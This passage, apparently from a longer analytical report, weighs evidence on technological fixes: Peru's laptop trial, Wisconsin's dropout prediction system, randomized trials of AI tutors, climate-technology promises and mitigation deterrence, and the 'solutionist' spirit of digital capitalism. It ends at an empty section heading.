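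Toyama would have predicted this result for weak schools. But all 531 schools were rural and poor, so the trial can't test the other half of his thesis, that better schools would have gained. Differences among the children provide a little evidence. Delays in finishing primary school were larger for those whose parents had less education, and the extra entertainment use came mainly from poorer households. Since the overall delay may be due to chance, the difference in delays between groups is even less certain.

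The fault may also lie partly with this particular device. Cueto and colleagues cite a study of Peruvian schools that got internet access, where second-graders scored 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations higher after five years. The study was not a randomized trial, but the gains grew each year, as one would expect if teachers were gradually learning to use the connection.

### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

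From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used over 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Staff could see each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About nine in ten pupils in the state graduate on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was 94% for White pupils and 75% for Black pupils.

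In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The system ranked a randomly chosen graduate as lower-risk than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time.

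Journalists described the same system as a failure. According to The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023), DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. Both accounts can be true, because pupils labelled high-risk were roughly three times as likely as the average pupil to miss graduating on time, yet most of them still graduated on time. The label could help a counsellor decide whom to see first, but a teacher who read it as a forecast would usually be mistaken.

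The ranking also had a racial flaw. A lower score meant higher risk, but among pupils whose real chance of graduating on time was 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school that started with the pupils ranked most at risk would have reached White pupils before equally vulnerable non-White classmates.

Some pupils objected to the labels themselves. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate from Kenosha, said in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that the system made pupils of colour feel separated, as if they "automatically have less". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues more generally that dropout prediction reproduces injustice no matter how accurate it is.

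Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels by comparing pupils on either side of the state's cutoff. A pupil was labeled high-risk if the score, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. Pupils just under and just over that line are practically the same, so a sharp difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label and whatever the school did about it. Those just inside the high-risk group were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. That would be a large effect, about the difference between a school somewhat below the middle of Wisconsin's rankings and one near the top. But only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the line to compare, so the plausible range ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12.

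So nobody can say with confidence that DEWS helped. The same range makes it unlikely that the high-risk label did much harm to the graduation chances of pupils near the cutoff. Two earlier randomized trials of similar systems, in 73 and 41 schools, found a small fall in chronic absence and little else.

The department recommended, but did not require, that schools prioritize high-risk pupils. It also ran training sessions and published guides, and about two-thirds of districts logged in each year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. A high-risk label might have led to tutoring in one school and nothing in another. If the labels had no effect, researchers can't tell whether the help failed or was never given.

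Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on all their data and another only on facts about a pupil's school and district, such as its size, budget and average test scores. Each model picked out the 11% of pupils it ranked most at risk. Of those picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the simpler one. They argue that this difference hardly matters for choosing whom to help. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate, it helps both groups equally.

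The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If help instead keeps a fixed share of would-be dropouts in school, the same help would prevent about a fifth more dropouts with the full model, because its list contains 39 non-graduates per hundred and the simpler model's contains 32. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it requires much less personal data, and it points towards remedies, such as smaller classes, that only a whole school can receive. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offered "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

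The simpler model does nearly as well because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts, and over 90% of the pupils in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of New York City. They say that in Wisconsin, identifying the pupils who need help is not hard, and the bottleneck is finding help that reliably works. An early-warning system treats dropping out as a problem of missing information, but the state already had most of what it needed to know.

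### Better predictions or more counsellors

In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Perdomo asked in general terms whether an institution that cannot help everyone does more good by improving its predictions of who needs help or by helping more people.

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils, 1,500 will drop out, and the counsellors have time to see 300. If they choose pupils at random, they will reach about 45 of the 1,500. If they use a predictor and half the pupils it flags are future dropouts, they will reach 150. A perfect predictor would raise that to 300, but nobody knows how to build one. The district could also reach 300 by keeping the less accurate predictor and hiring twice as many counsellors, which it already knows how to do. Even with a perfect predictor, the original number of counsellors would miss 1,200 of the pupils who will drop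 out.

Moving from random choice to the half-right predictor more than triples the number of dropouts reached without hiring anyone, so a basic predictor may be well worth having. But its hit rate would probably fall as the counsellors went further down the list. If it were right about only 40% of the second 300 pupils, the larger team would reach 270 dropouts. These figures also count only the pupils a counsellor sees. If counselling persuades one in five to stay, reaching 300 dropouts keeps 60 in school, and if it persuades nobody, none of the options reduces dropout.

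In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues turn this into a formula. Call the share of people the service can see α and the share who most need help β, and let V be the fraction of the neediest whom the service finds. Random choice gives V = α, which is 3% in the example. Perfect prediction gives V = min(α, β)/β, which is 0.03/0.15, or 20%. Between those extremes they use a quantity that Perdomo introduced, the prediction-access ratio:

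prediction-access ratio = (rise in V from slightly more capacity) ÷ (rise in V from slightly better prediction)

Better prediction means a small rise in R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. A ratio of 2 means the extra capacity finds twice as many additional needy people as the better predictions do. A planner should then pay for the capacity unless it costs more than twice as much as the better predictions. The ratio doesn't include prices, so planners have to supply them, and more staff are usually expensive.

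Perdomo shows that the ratio can exceed 1 when a service reaches only a small share of people, whether its predictions are good or bad. These results come from simplified mathematical models and apply only where there are fewer places than people who would benefit. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to other design choices and cites Wisconsin as a case where a warning system could deliver much of its value without predictions about individuals.

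Toyama argues that a weak institution wastes a good tool. The formal models in this work make his idea more precise by letting researchers calculate how much a better tool helps at a given level of staffing, and sometimes it helps a lot.

### Three AI tutors in 2026

Human tutoring is one of the most effective things a school can offer, with an average gain of about 0.3 SD in randomized trials, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil each year. AI tutors are attractive because they can talk to each pupil for almost nothing. Three trials in 2026 found very different effects.

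*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by researchers from Google and the education group Fab AI, describes a trial in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used Google's Gemini chatbot for half of class time. In the Gemini lessons, teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. After eight weeks of use, pupils in the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary lessons, more than a year's typical progress in poorer countries.

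Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two years. In each school they randomly picked one or two of the three grades, and the weaker mathematics pupils in those grades practised on the Khan Academy website during their daily remedial sessions. Pupils could click once to open Khanmigo, a chatbot that asked guiding questions and gave hints but not answers. The pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what would be expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without the chatbot. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

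The third trial, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. In courses where only some sections had an AI tutor, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections that had it. Across all the courses, the loss was 0.29 SD and less certain. Students with the tutor were also 0.9 SD less active on the course website, and the estimated loss in grades was larger for those who were the first in their family to attend university.

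| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learners** | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils behind in mathematics, grades 6 to 8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| **Use of the tutor** | Teachers built lessons around it | Pupils could click on it while practising | Students had access through their course |
| **Comparison group** | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Sections without the tutor |
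| **Measure** | Tests by an outside firm | District benchmark test | Final grades |
| **Effect** | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The pupil-level results from Sierra Leone fit amplification well. Pupils who began one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and those who began one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. In an appendix that splits the results by grade, eighth-graders gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders ended up slightly behind their classmates in ordinary lessons. Only 16 seventh-grade classes took part, so I would not give that loss much weight, but it fits the same pattern.

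Toyama's idea of amplification fits the schools in Sierra Leone less well. Qualified teachers are scarce there, and these schools had far less to amplify than American ones, yet they showed the largest gain of the three. Toyama can account for this because he allows for building capacity alongside the technology. The project trained the teachers for a day, supplied the devices and stationed a monitor at each school to charge them and fix faults. Google says the programme "is not a technological fix" and calls the teachers' part essential.

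The trial only partly fits Woodhouse and Sarewitz's law. As they would expect, the stronger pupils in each class gained most, but children in one of the world's poorest countries gained more than children in Tennessee. Inequality could grow within classrooms while shrinking between countries.

The Tennessee results support Toyama's argument about intent. Pupils had the software, the time and a supervising teacher, and most still didn't ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the chatbot can already tutor a motivated pupil well, but few pupils use it that way. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan instead emphasises an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation in the second year.

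Even the smaller figure may be good value, because the programme cost about $15 per pupil a year. If human tutoring costs $3,000, it produces roughly four times the gain for 200 times the money. The $15 excludes the staff who supervised the sessions, whom the district was already paying. A critic who looks only at the small gains would miss this difference in cost. An enthusiast would be wrong to credit the AI, since ordinary practice exercises probably produced most of the gain.

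The university result is the hardest for the amplification thesis to explain. Undergraduates have already succeeded at school and their instructors know the subject, so if the thesis were right, a tutor should have helped. Perhaps the students mostly wanted to finish their work with less effort, and the tutor amplified this wish. But the thesis can easily explain any result this way after the event. To test it, researchers would have to measure motivation and teaching quality beforehand and then predict who will gain. Some evidence also directly contradicts it. In a study that Oreopoulos and Low cite, researchers gave human tutors live suggestions from a language model, and the pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most.

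### How much the design explains

The three results are closer than they look. The plausible range for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which includes the Tennessee estimate. The comparison groups also differed. Many control pupils in Tennessee used other mathematics software, so that trial partly compared one program with another, whereas the Sierra Leonean pupils were compared with classmates in ordinary lessons. The university figure depends on final grades, and only 30 instructors took part, so a few unusual classes could have changed it considerably. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that the way instructors use AI in such studies depends on the instructor, the subject and the university, all of which differ elsewhere.

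The three trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, so experiments that change only the tool's design are more useful. Oreopoulos and Low describe one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without it. Students whose version gave only tutoring-style guidance did not do worse. But Khanmigo also withheld answers, and few pupils talked to it, so a careful design can prevent harm without producing much learning.

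Who designs the tool may also matter. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that learning improved when instructors built their own AI tools for 55 science and engineering classes with 7,200 students. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, also with undergraduates. Instructors who agree to build a tool for their own class are probably keener than most, which would fit Toyama's argument. The students' age does not settle whether AI helps them learn, either. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that a researcher behind the discouraging university study also worked on one hinting that a little AI-powered practice might help struggling middle-school pupils.

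The most direct test of Toyama's advice to invest in the carpenter comes from northern India. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports an experiment in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, all with access to Khan Academy. Strengthening the supervision and practical support around the software raised learning sharply. Since every school already had the program, the extra learning came from the people who helped them use it.

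## Waiting for a future technology: the case of climate change

Researchers could test the laptops in Peru, but they cannot test a machine that nobody has built. Some critics argue that even an unbuilt machine can do harm, because governments and firms that expect it have a reason to put off what they could do today. Weinberg hoped that a fix would allow time for reform, but these critics argue that governments waste the time that the promise of a fix gives them.

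The argument depends on three claims: people believe the promise of a future technology, the belief makes them do less now, and the technology arrives late or never. If the technology does arrive on time and works, doing less in the meantime may have been sensible, just as a family might reasonably not repair a boiler that is being replaced next month.

Climate change is the usual test case, partly because we can estimate how much warming delay causes. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 30 years, the total would be 600 billion tonnes. Waiting ten years before starting would add another 400 billion, or about 0.18°C. A clean technology that arrived in the tenth year could prevent later warming, but it would not undo the warming caused by the delay.

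### Thirty years of promises

*The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, by McLaren and Markusson of Lancaster University, divides climate policy since about 1990 into five phases. In each phase, negotiators expressed their goal in a new form, and new technologies were promised as the means of meeting it.

| Form of the target | Key summit | Technologies promised |
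|---|---|---|
| Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Rio, 1992 | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon |
| Percentage cuts in emissions | Kyoto, 1997 | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| A set concentration, such as 450 parts per million | Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon capture, first bioenergy schemes that remove carbon |
| A total budget of carbon dioxide | Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Removing carbon from the air |
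| A limit on warming, such as 1.5°C | Paris, 2015 | More kinds of carbon removal, with sunlight reflection perhaps next |

McLaren (2020) acknowledges in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* that the changes look like steady scientific progress, but he and Markusson think politics shaped them too. Their examples come mainly from Britain, where the government of the early 1990s hoped to revive nuclear power but completed only one more plant. Engineers then promised that carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at a power station and buries it, would cut emissions from fossil fuel plants by up to 90%. Companies built very little of it, but the idea of a "capture-ready" plant, which could add the equipment later, helped new fossil fuel power stations go ahead. Capture plants can now trap about 50 million tonnes a year worldwide, roughly 0.1% of energy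 emissions.

Bioenergy with carbon capture came next. Farmers would grow plants, power stations would burn them, and engineers would bury the carbon dioxide, so each round would remove some from the air. This was very useful to researchers who run integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified economy with a simplified climate to find the cheapest way to meet a target. Emissions were still rising, and almost the only way to reach the target in the models was to assume that somebody would remove the excess later.

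Discounting also makes waiting look cheaper in these models. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 to avoid today and $200 to remove in 50 years. If a modeller discounts future costs at 5% a year, the removal costs about $17 in today's terms, so the cheapest plan is to emit the tonne now and remove it later. People in 50 years would still have to pay the full $200, and the removal technology would have to work.

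McLaren and Markusson do not accuse anyone of bad faith, and they allow that scientists may make promises sincerely and that the delay may become visible only in hindsight. They also say that a promised technology stays in policy more because it is easy to model and fits the current form of the target than because of its likely effect on the climate.

Their evidence that the technologies are unreliable is strong, at least for carbon capture, but their evidence that the promises caused the delay is weaker. President George H. W. Bush told the Rio summit that the American way of life was not up for negotiation, and a government with that attitude might have done just as little without any promise. Britain is also an awkward example, because its domestic emissions have roughly halved since 1990, largely as gas and then wind replaced coal. Solar and wind power, which did arrive, hardly appear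 among the promises.

Markusson et al. define "mitigation deterrence" as the concern that actual or expected carbon removal will reduce or delay efforts to cut emissions. Others call this "moral hazard", a term from insurance, where people may take less care because they are covered. Hiar (2024), in *Carbon removal experts*, reports a survey in which specialists in carbon removal thought their own field could have this effect. Their knowledge of the technology does not make them experts on how voters and ministers will react to it.

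The economists Edenhofer, Franks and colleagues (2024) reasonably reply, in *The Economics of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, that removal makes climate policy more flexible and cheaper, and would let the world return to a temperature target after overshooting it. Removal could offset emissions that are very expensive to eliminate, such as those from long-haul aircraft. Planning on removal and cutting emissions a little more slowly is then sensible, but only if removal will be available in the quantities the plan assumes.

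### Do people do less when they hear of a fix?

The best evidence that an easy remedy weakens support for a harder one comes from a study of a "nudge", which is barely a technology. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked Americans to imagine that they were policymakers. In the first of six experiments, with 201 people, 70% of those offered only a carbon tax of $40 a ton chose to introduce it. Among those also offered the nudge, which would enroll households with a renewable electricity supplier unless they opted out, only 55% chose the tax, although they could choose both.

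A larger repeat found smaller falls in support for the tax, from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the researchers stressed how much it would cost people. Neither fall was statistically significant. In another experiment, with 802 people, support fell from 45% to 26%. A nudge about pensions left it unchanged at 44%, so reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not fully explain the fall. People with experience of public policy showed the effect too. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax if they considered it first and 59% if they considered the nudge first.

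The last experiment suggests that support for the tax fell because people overestimated the nudge, which honest labelling can prevent. Support was 60% when people had considered the nudge, but 72% when the researchers had also told them how little it would achieve. That information did not make people like the nudge any less. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the nudge was a policy that governments could adopt immediately, not a future invention.

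Solar geoengineering is a better stand-in for a distant invention. Its advocates propose to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Hearing about it might give people an excuse to go on burning coal, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, looked for such an effect among 2,284 Americans. They advertised the study as being about current topics to hide its purpose. Participants each read about one of three subjects: solar geoengineering, ordinary ways to cut emissions, or racism. They could then give money they had just earned to charity.

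After reading about geoengineering, 15.4% of participants gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% after reading about ordinary measures and 14.8% after reading about racism. Support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.71, 3.81 and 3.80 respectively. None of the differences was significant. Because a small study can miss a real effect, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. They ruled out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the chance of donating and of more than 0.21 points in support for the tax. The limit for the tax is about 0.15 standard deviations, half the average effect in the nudge experiments.

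Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental charity in three experiments with about 340,000 observations. Some advertisements mentioned solar geoengineering or carbon removal, and others mentioned only cutting emissions. Except with extreme messages, the choice made little difference to how many people liked the charity's page or signed up for its newsletter. Liking a page takes almost no effort, so this is weak evidence about what people would sacrifice. In a 2024 survey experiment with 2,509 Americans, those who read a balanced account of solar geoengineering supported emission cuts about as much as those who did not. People who read the account without a message about cutting emissions worried slightly more about global warming.

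Earlier results are mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo list an American study in which support for cutting emissions fell, a German one in which people became more willing to pay for climate measures, and a British one that found no effect. In the American study, the size of the fall depended on how the researchers described the technology. Results for carbon removal are also mixed. A team including Kaitlin Raimi at the University of Michigan found that learning about some kinds of removal could weaken support for cutting emissions. But a later study by Raimi and her colleagues did not find this, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*. News of real progress does not seem to make people complacent, since the preregistered experiment in *Good news about good news* found that factual reports of progress had no average effect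 on Americans' willingness to pay more tax.

A large Dutch survey appears to contradict all this. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* analyses 23,395 people and estimates that believing technology alone can solve climate change makes someone 18.7% less likely to be willing to give 1% of their monthly income to address it. But the researchers estimated this effect with a statistical model, without assigning the belief at random. The influence may also run the other way, since people who do not want to pay have a motive to believe that technology will make payment unnecessary.

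Reading one balanced paragraph therefore has little effect on most people. This does not show that the promises in McLaren and Markusson's history were harmless, because those came from governments and industries over many years and were seldom balanced. Their claim also concerns ministers and modellers more than the public. A survey cannot show whether a minister approved a power station because someone had called it capture-ready. Researchers would need the planning files, or a comparison of similar governments that counted on different amounts of future carbon removal.

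### AI as the next promise

AI executives have made a similar promise. In a 2024 essay, Sam Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expects to become commonplace. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said the same year that data centres would add at most 6% to energy demand and that AI would "certainly" save more than that. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went furthest, telling a conference on AI and energy in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

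Schmidt is unusually clear that he thinks limits on AI's own energy use should wait. His remark also wrongly assumes that missing the 1.5°C target makes further emissions harmless, when 1.8°C of warming would still be better than 2°C.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the standard estimates of that energy use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand. In November 2026 the agency still warned that consumption could double, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI accounts for only part of this consumption, but it drives the growth. Consumption rose 17% in 2025 across all data centres and 50% in those that focus on AI, according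 to Jones (2026) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*.

The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the total and roughly a twelfth of the increase. Each AI task needs much less energy than it used to, as the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes, but people are using AI more and for heavier work. The effect on individual companies can be large. Google reported that its emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019 (cited in Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

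Nobody has a reliable total for the emissions that AI has helped to avoid. Google estimated that five of its products, including a smart thermostat and fuel-saving routes in its maps, helped people avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. That is more than the company emitted, but less than 0.1% of the world's emissions from energy. The estimate also relies on Google's own assumptions about what would have happened without these products, and some drivers might have taken the fuel-saving routes anyway.

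In 2025 the IEA made the more ambitious estimate that industries, power companies and drivers could avoid about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035 by widely adopting existing AI tools, while electricity for data centres would cause under 1%. So Gates could turn out to be roughly right that AI will save more than it uses, which critics miss if they count only the data centres. But a 5% cut would leave most of the problem unsolved, and the estimate depends on adoption, which is going slowly. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of world energy demand, and that only 10% of electricity consumption falls under open data policies. A more powerful model would not remove these institutional obstacles.

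Only one of these experiments tested how people respond to hopeful claims about AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good news, bad news or no news about AI's effect on the environment. Good news raised optimism about that effect by 20.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It also raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points and reduced support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 4.2 points, though the reduction was not significant at the usual 5% level. Bad news increased support for the rules by 5.4 points.

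Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about carbon taxes or emission cuts, so they cannot say whether faith in AI weakens support for climate policy in general. They did find that good news about software that saves energy in buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, which helps the executives' case with the public. People seem to treat "AI" as one thing, so a thermostat's energy savings can improve the reputation of a product that doesn't save energy.

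### Solar panels and batteries

Some technologies do arrive. Solar panels cost over $100 per watt in today's money in the mid-1970s, and they now cost well under 30 cents. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that in 2025, for the first time, solar power contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply. Battery packs for electric cars have become more than 90% cheaper since 2010.

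These advances made clean electricity easier for politicians to support, because they could offer voters the cheapest electricity available instead of asking them to pay extra. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Texas, where few politicians campaign on climate change, has become one of the largest producers of solar power in the United States. An advocate of technological fixes could fairly say that cheap panels achieved more than three decades of appeals to consumers' consciences did.

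However, governments paid for much of this progress while the panels were still expensive. The United States funded research and bought panels in bulk in the 1970s, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners a high price for their solar electricity for 20 years, paid for by other electricity customers. Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production to meet the demand, with cheap loans and land from local governments. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) traced about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to larger factories, private research and growing experience, and credited government policies with creating much of the market that made these possible. Norway similarly exempted electric cars from purchase taxes in the 1990s, when there were hardly any good ones, and they now account for more than nine in ten new cars there.

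If Germany had waited for solar panels to become cheap, their price would have taken much longer to fall. With carbon capture, governments mostly funded studies, pilot plants and competitions while companies went on building ordinary power stations. Buying early may not work for every technology, however. Solar panels are small and identical, so manufacturers could improve them over millions of units, whereas each capture plant is a large engineering project of its own. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules would have favoured the panels. So far, though, the panels have mostly added to the world's energy supply. Global emissions from fossil fuels are still at or near a record, so even with cheap clean power, governments still face the harder decision to close coal and gas plants.

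A government that expects AI to reduce emissions could follow the German example. It could pay grid operators to install existing forecasting software, publish the savings, and keep its other climate measures until the savings are large enough to replace them.

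## Solving problems as a justification for profit

When a company promises that its AI will fix the climate, it gives people a reason to approve of its profits, to work for it and to leave it unregulated. Sociologists have studied such beliefs for more than a century under the name "the spirit of capitalism".

### From Calvinists to project managers

The German economist Werner Sombart used the phrase "spirit of capitalism" in 1902 for the mixture of greed and calculation that he saw in early capitalists. Max Weber borrowed it soon afterwards and used it instead for the belief that making money is a duty. A merchant who merely liked being rich could retire once he had enough, but Weber's businessmen thought idleness was a moral failing. He traced this attitude largely to Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save and came to treat success at work as a sign that they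 were among the chosen. Weber thought capitalism needed this belief only to get started, because competition then ruined anyone who did not pursue profit, whatever they believed.

In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello argued that wages explain why people stay in a job, but not why able managers and engineers commit themselves to it. For that, they need to think the work is worthwhile, so each period of capitalism has its own spirit, an "ideology that justifies engagement in capitalism". In the 19th century, the ideals were thrift and the responsible head of a family firm. By the middle of the 20th, they were planning and efficiency, with the manager as hero. Since the 1970s, the ideal has been a person who moves flexibly from one project to the next.

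Boltanski and Chiapello also explained that the justification changes because business leaders defuse criticism by adopting part of it. Some critics of capitalism complain about poverty, inequality and selfishness, while others, whom Boltanski and Chiapello call artistic critics, complain that work is dull, hierarchical and inauthentic. From the 1970s, business leaders answered the artistic critics by praising flat hierarchies and self-reliance, which also suited employers who wanted a more flexible and less secure workforce.

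### Doing good by doing well

Oliver Nachtwey and Timo Seidl (2020), in *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, argue that a further spirit of capitalism, solutionism, has since formed in the technology industry. They take the word from Morozov but add profit to his definition. In their version, people earn respect by using both technology and business skill to solve social problems. Larry Page, a founder of Google, read a biography of the inventor Nikola Tesla as a boy and concluded that he would rather be like Edison, because Tesla could barely pay for his research. Solutionists look down equally on inventors who cannot sell anything and Wall Street traders who have no mission.

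Solutionists think that making a fortune is itself a good deed, whether or not the entrepreneur later gives it away, as Andrew Carnegie did with the money he made in steel. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis advises anyone who wants to become a billionaire to help a billion people. Nachtwey and Seidl compare this view to Calvinism, because solutionists take commercial success as evidence that they are doing good. Commercial success is unreliable evidence of that, since a casino can make a fortune without helping anybody. The doctors who developed oral rehydration, a cheap mixture of sugar, salt and water, saved millions of children from dying of diarrhoea but had almost nothing to sell.

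This solutionist spirit gives business an answer to critics who say it ignores the common good, a complaint that grew louder with the anti-globalisation protests around 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. It also leaves the economic order unchanged. Nachtwey and Seidl give the example of Even, a company whose software helped workers with irregular pay manage their budgets, when the alternatives included higher minimum wages and stronger unions. Technology companies also absorb complaints about their own products. When former insiders attacked social media as addictive, Facebook adopted their slogan, "time well spent", and offered tools for tracking use.

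### Counting the justifications

Nachtwey and Seidl tested how far the belief had spread by comparing three collections of text. The first contained 90 interviews, speeches and similar documents, split into paragraphs, from founders, executives and investors who had made their money in internet-era companies and were on the 2015 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. The paper mentions 30 of these people, but its appendix names only 28, all men, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. The second collection came from *Wired*, the technology industry's favourite magazine, and the third from *Harvard Business Review*, which managers in every industry read.

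| | Paragraphs | Years | Coded by hand | Appeals to solutionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology leaders** | 2,326 | 2009–2018 | 398 | Most common, closely followed by appeals to the market and efficiency |
| ***Wired*** | 1,514,839 | 1993–2019 | 591 | Considerable, especially after the dot-com crash and the financial crisis |
| ***Harvard Business Review*** | 161,204 | 1985–2020 | 529 | Marginal, with perhaps a slight recent rise |

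Coders sorted 1,518 paragraphs into nine values, including free competition, efficiency, originality, the public good and sustainability, and a residual category for paragraphs that appealed to none clearly. A leader who defended driverless cars because a million people a year die on the roads counted as solutionist. One who said that friendship was no excuse for failing to make a profit counted as appealing to the market. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.7, which is acceptable but not high. Two coders agreed that 99 paragraphs were solutionist. In most disagreements, one coder had chosen the residual category. But when only one coder called a paragraph solutionist, the other most often called it an appeal to the market (21 times). This is partly a weakness of the solutionist category, because solutionists claim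 that profit and the public good go together, so one paragraph can express both.

Nachtwey and Seidl then used software to estimate the proportions in the rest. Their method, called readme, looks for the mix of categories that best accounts for the words in the whole collection. It does not label each paragraph, because labeling errors can add up. If 10% of paragraphs are solutionist, for example, a program that catches 80% of them but also mislabels 10% of the others as solutionist would put the share at 17%. On paragraphs they had already coded by hand, readme's estimates were roughly right, but it underestimated the residual category and overestimated the others.

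They therefore warn against interpreting small differences. Their main result, that solutionism came first among the technology leaders, rests on a narrow lead, so it is safer to conclude that these men appealed to it about as often as to the ordinary business values of competition and efficiency. The difference between the technology leaders and *Harvard Business Review* is much larger. Trends in the magazine also support Boltanski and Chiapello's history, since appeals to flexibility and projects grew there in the 1990s while appeals to planning and the public good declined.

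The comparison has two further problems. Nachtwey and Seidl looked for documents in which the leaders explained their motives or beliefs, but took nearly everything available from the magazines. Almost anyone sounds nobler when explaining the purpose of their career than when reviewing a product, so some of the gap probably comes from the kind of text. They had also defined solutionism by reading documents by and about the same elite in 2017, so they were likely to find it there.

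The final version appeared in *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2023. *Improving the world à la Silicon Valley* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2023), an article from Nachtwey's university, reports the same findings for all three sources. It gives the total as more than 1.7 million excerpts, compared with 1.68 million in the working paper, so some figures in the final version probably differ slightly from those in the working paper.

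### Cheap talk?

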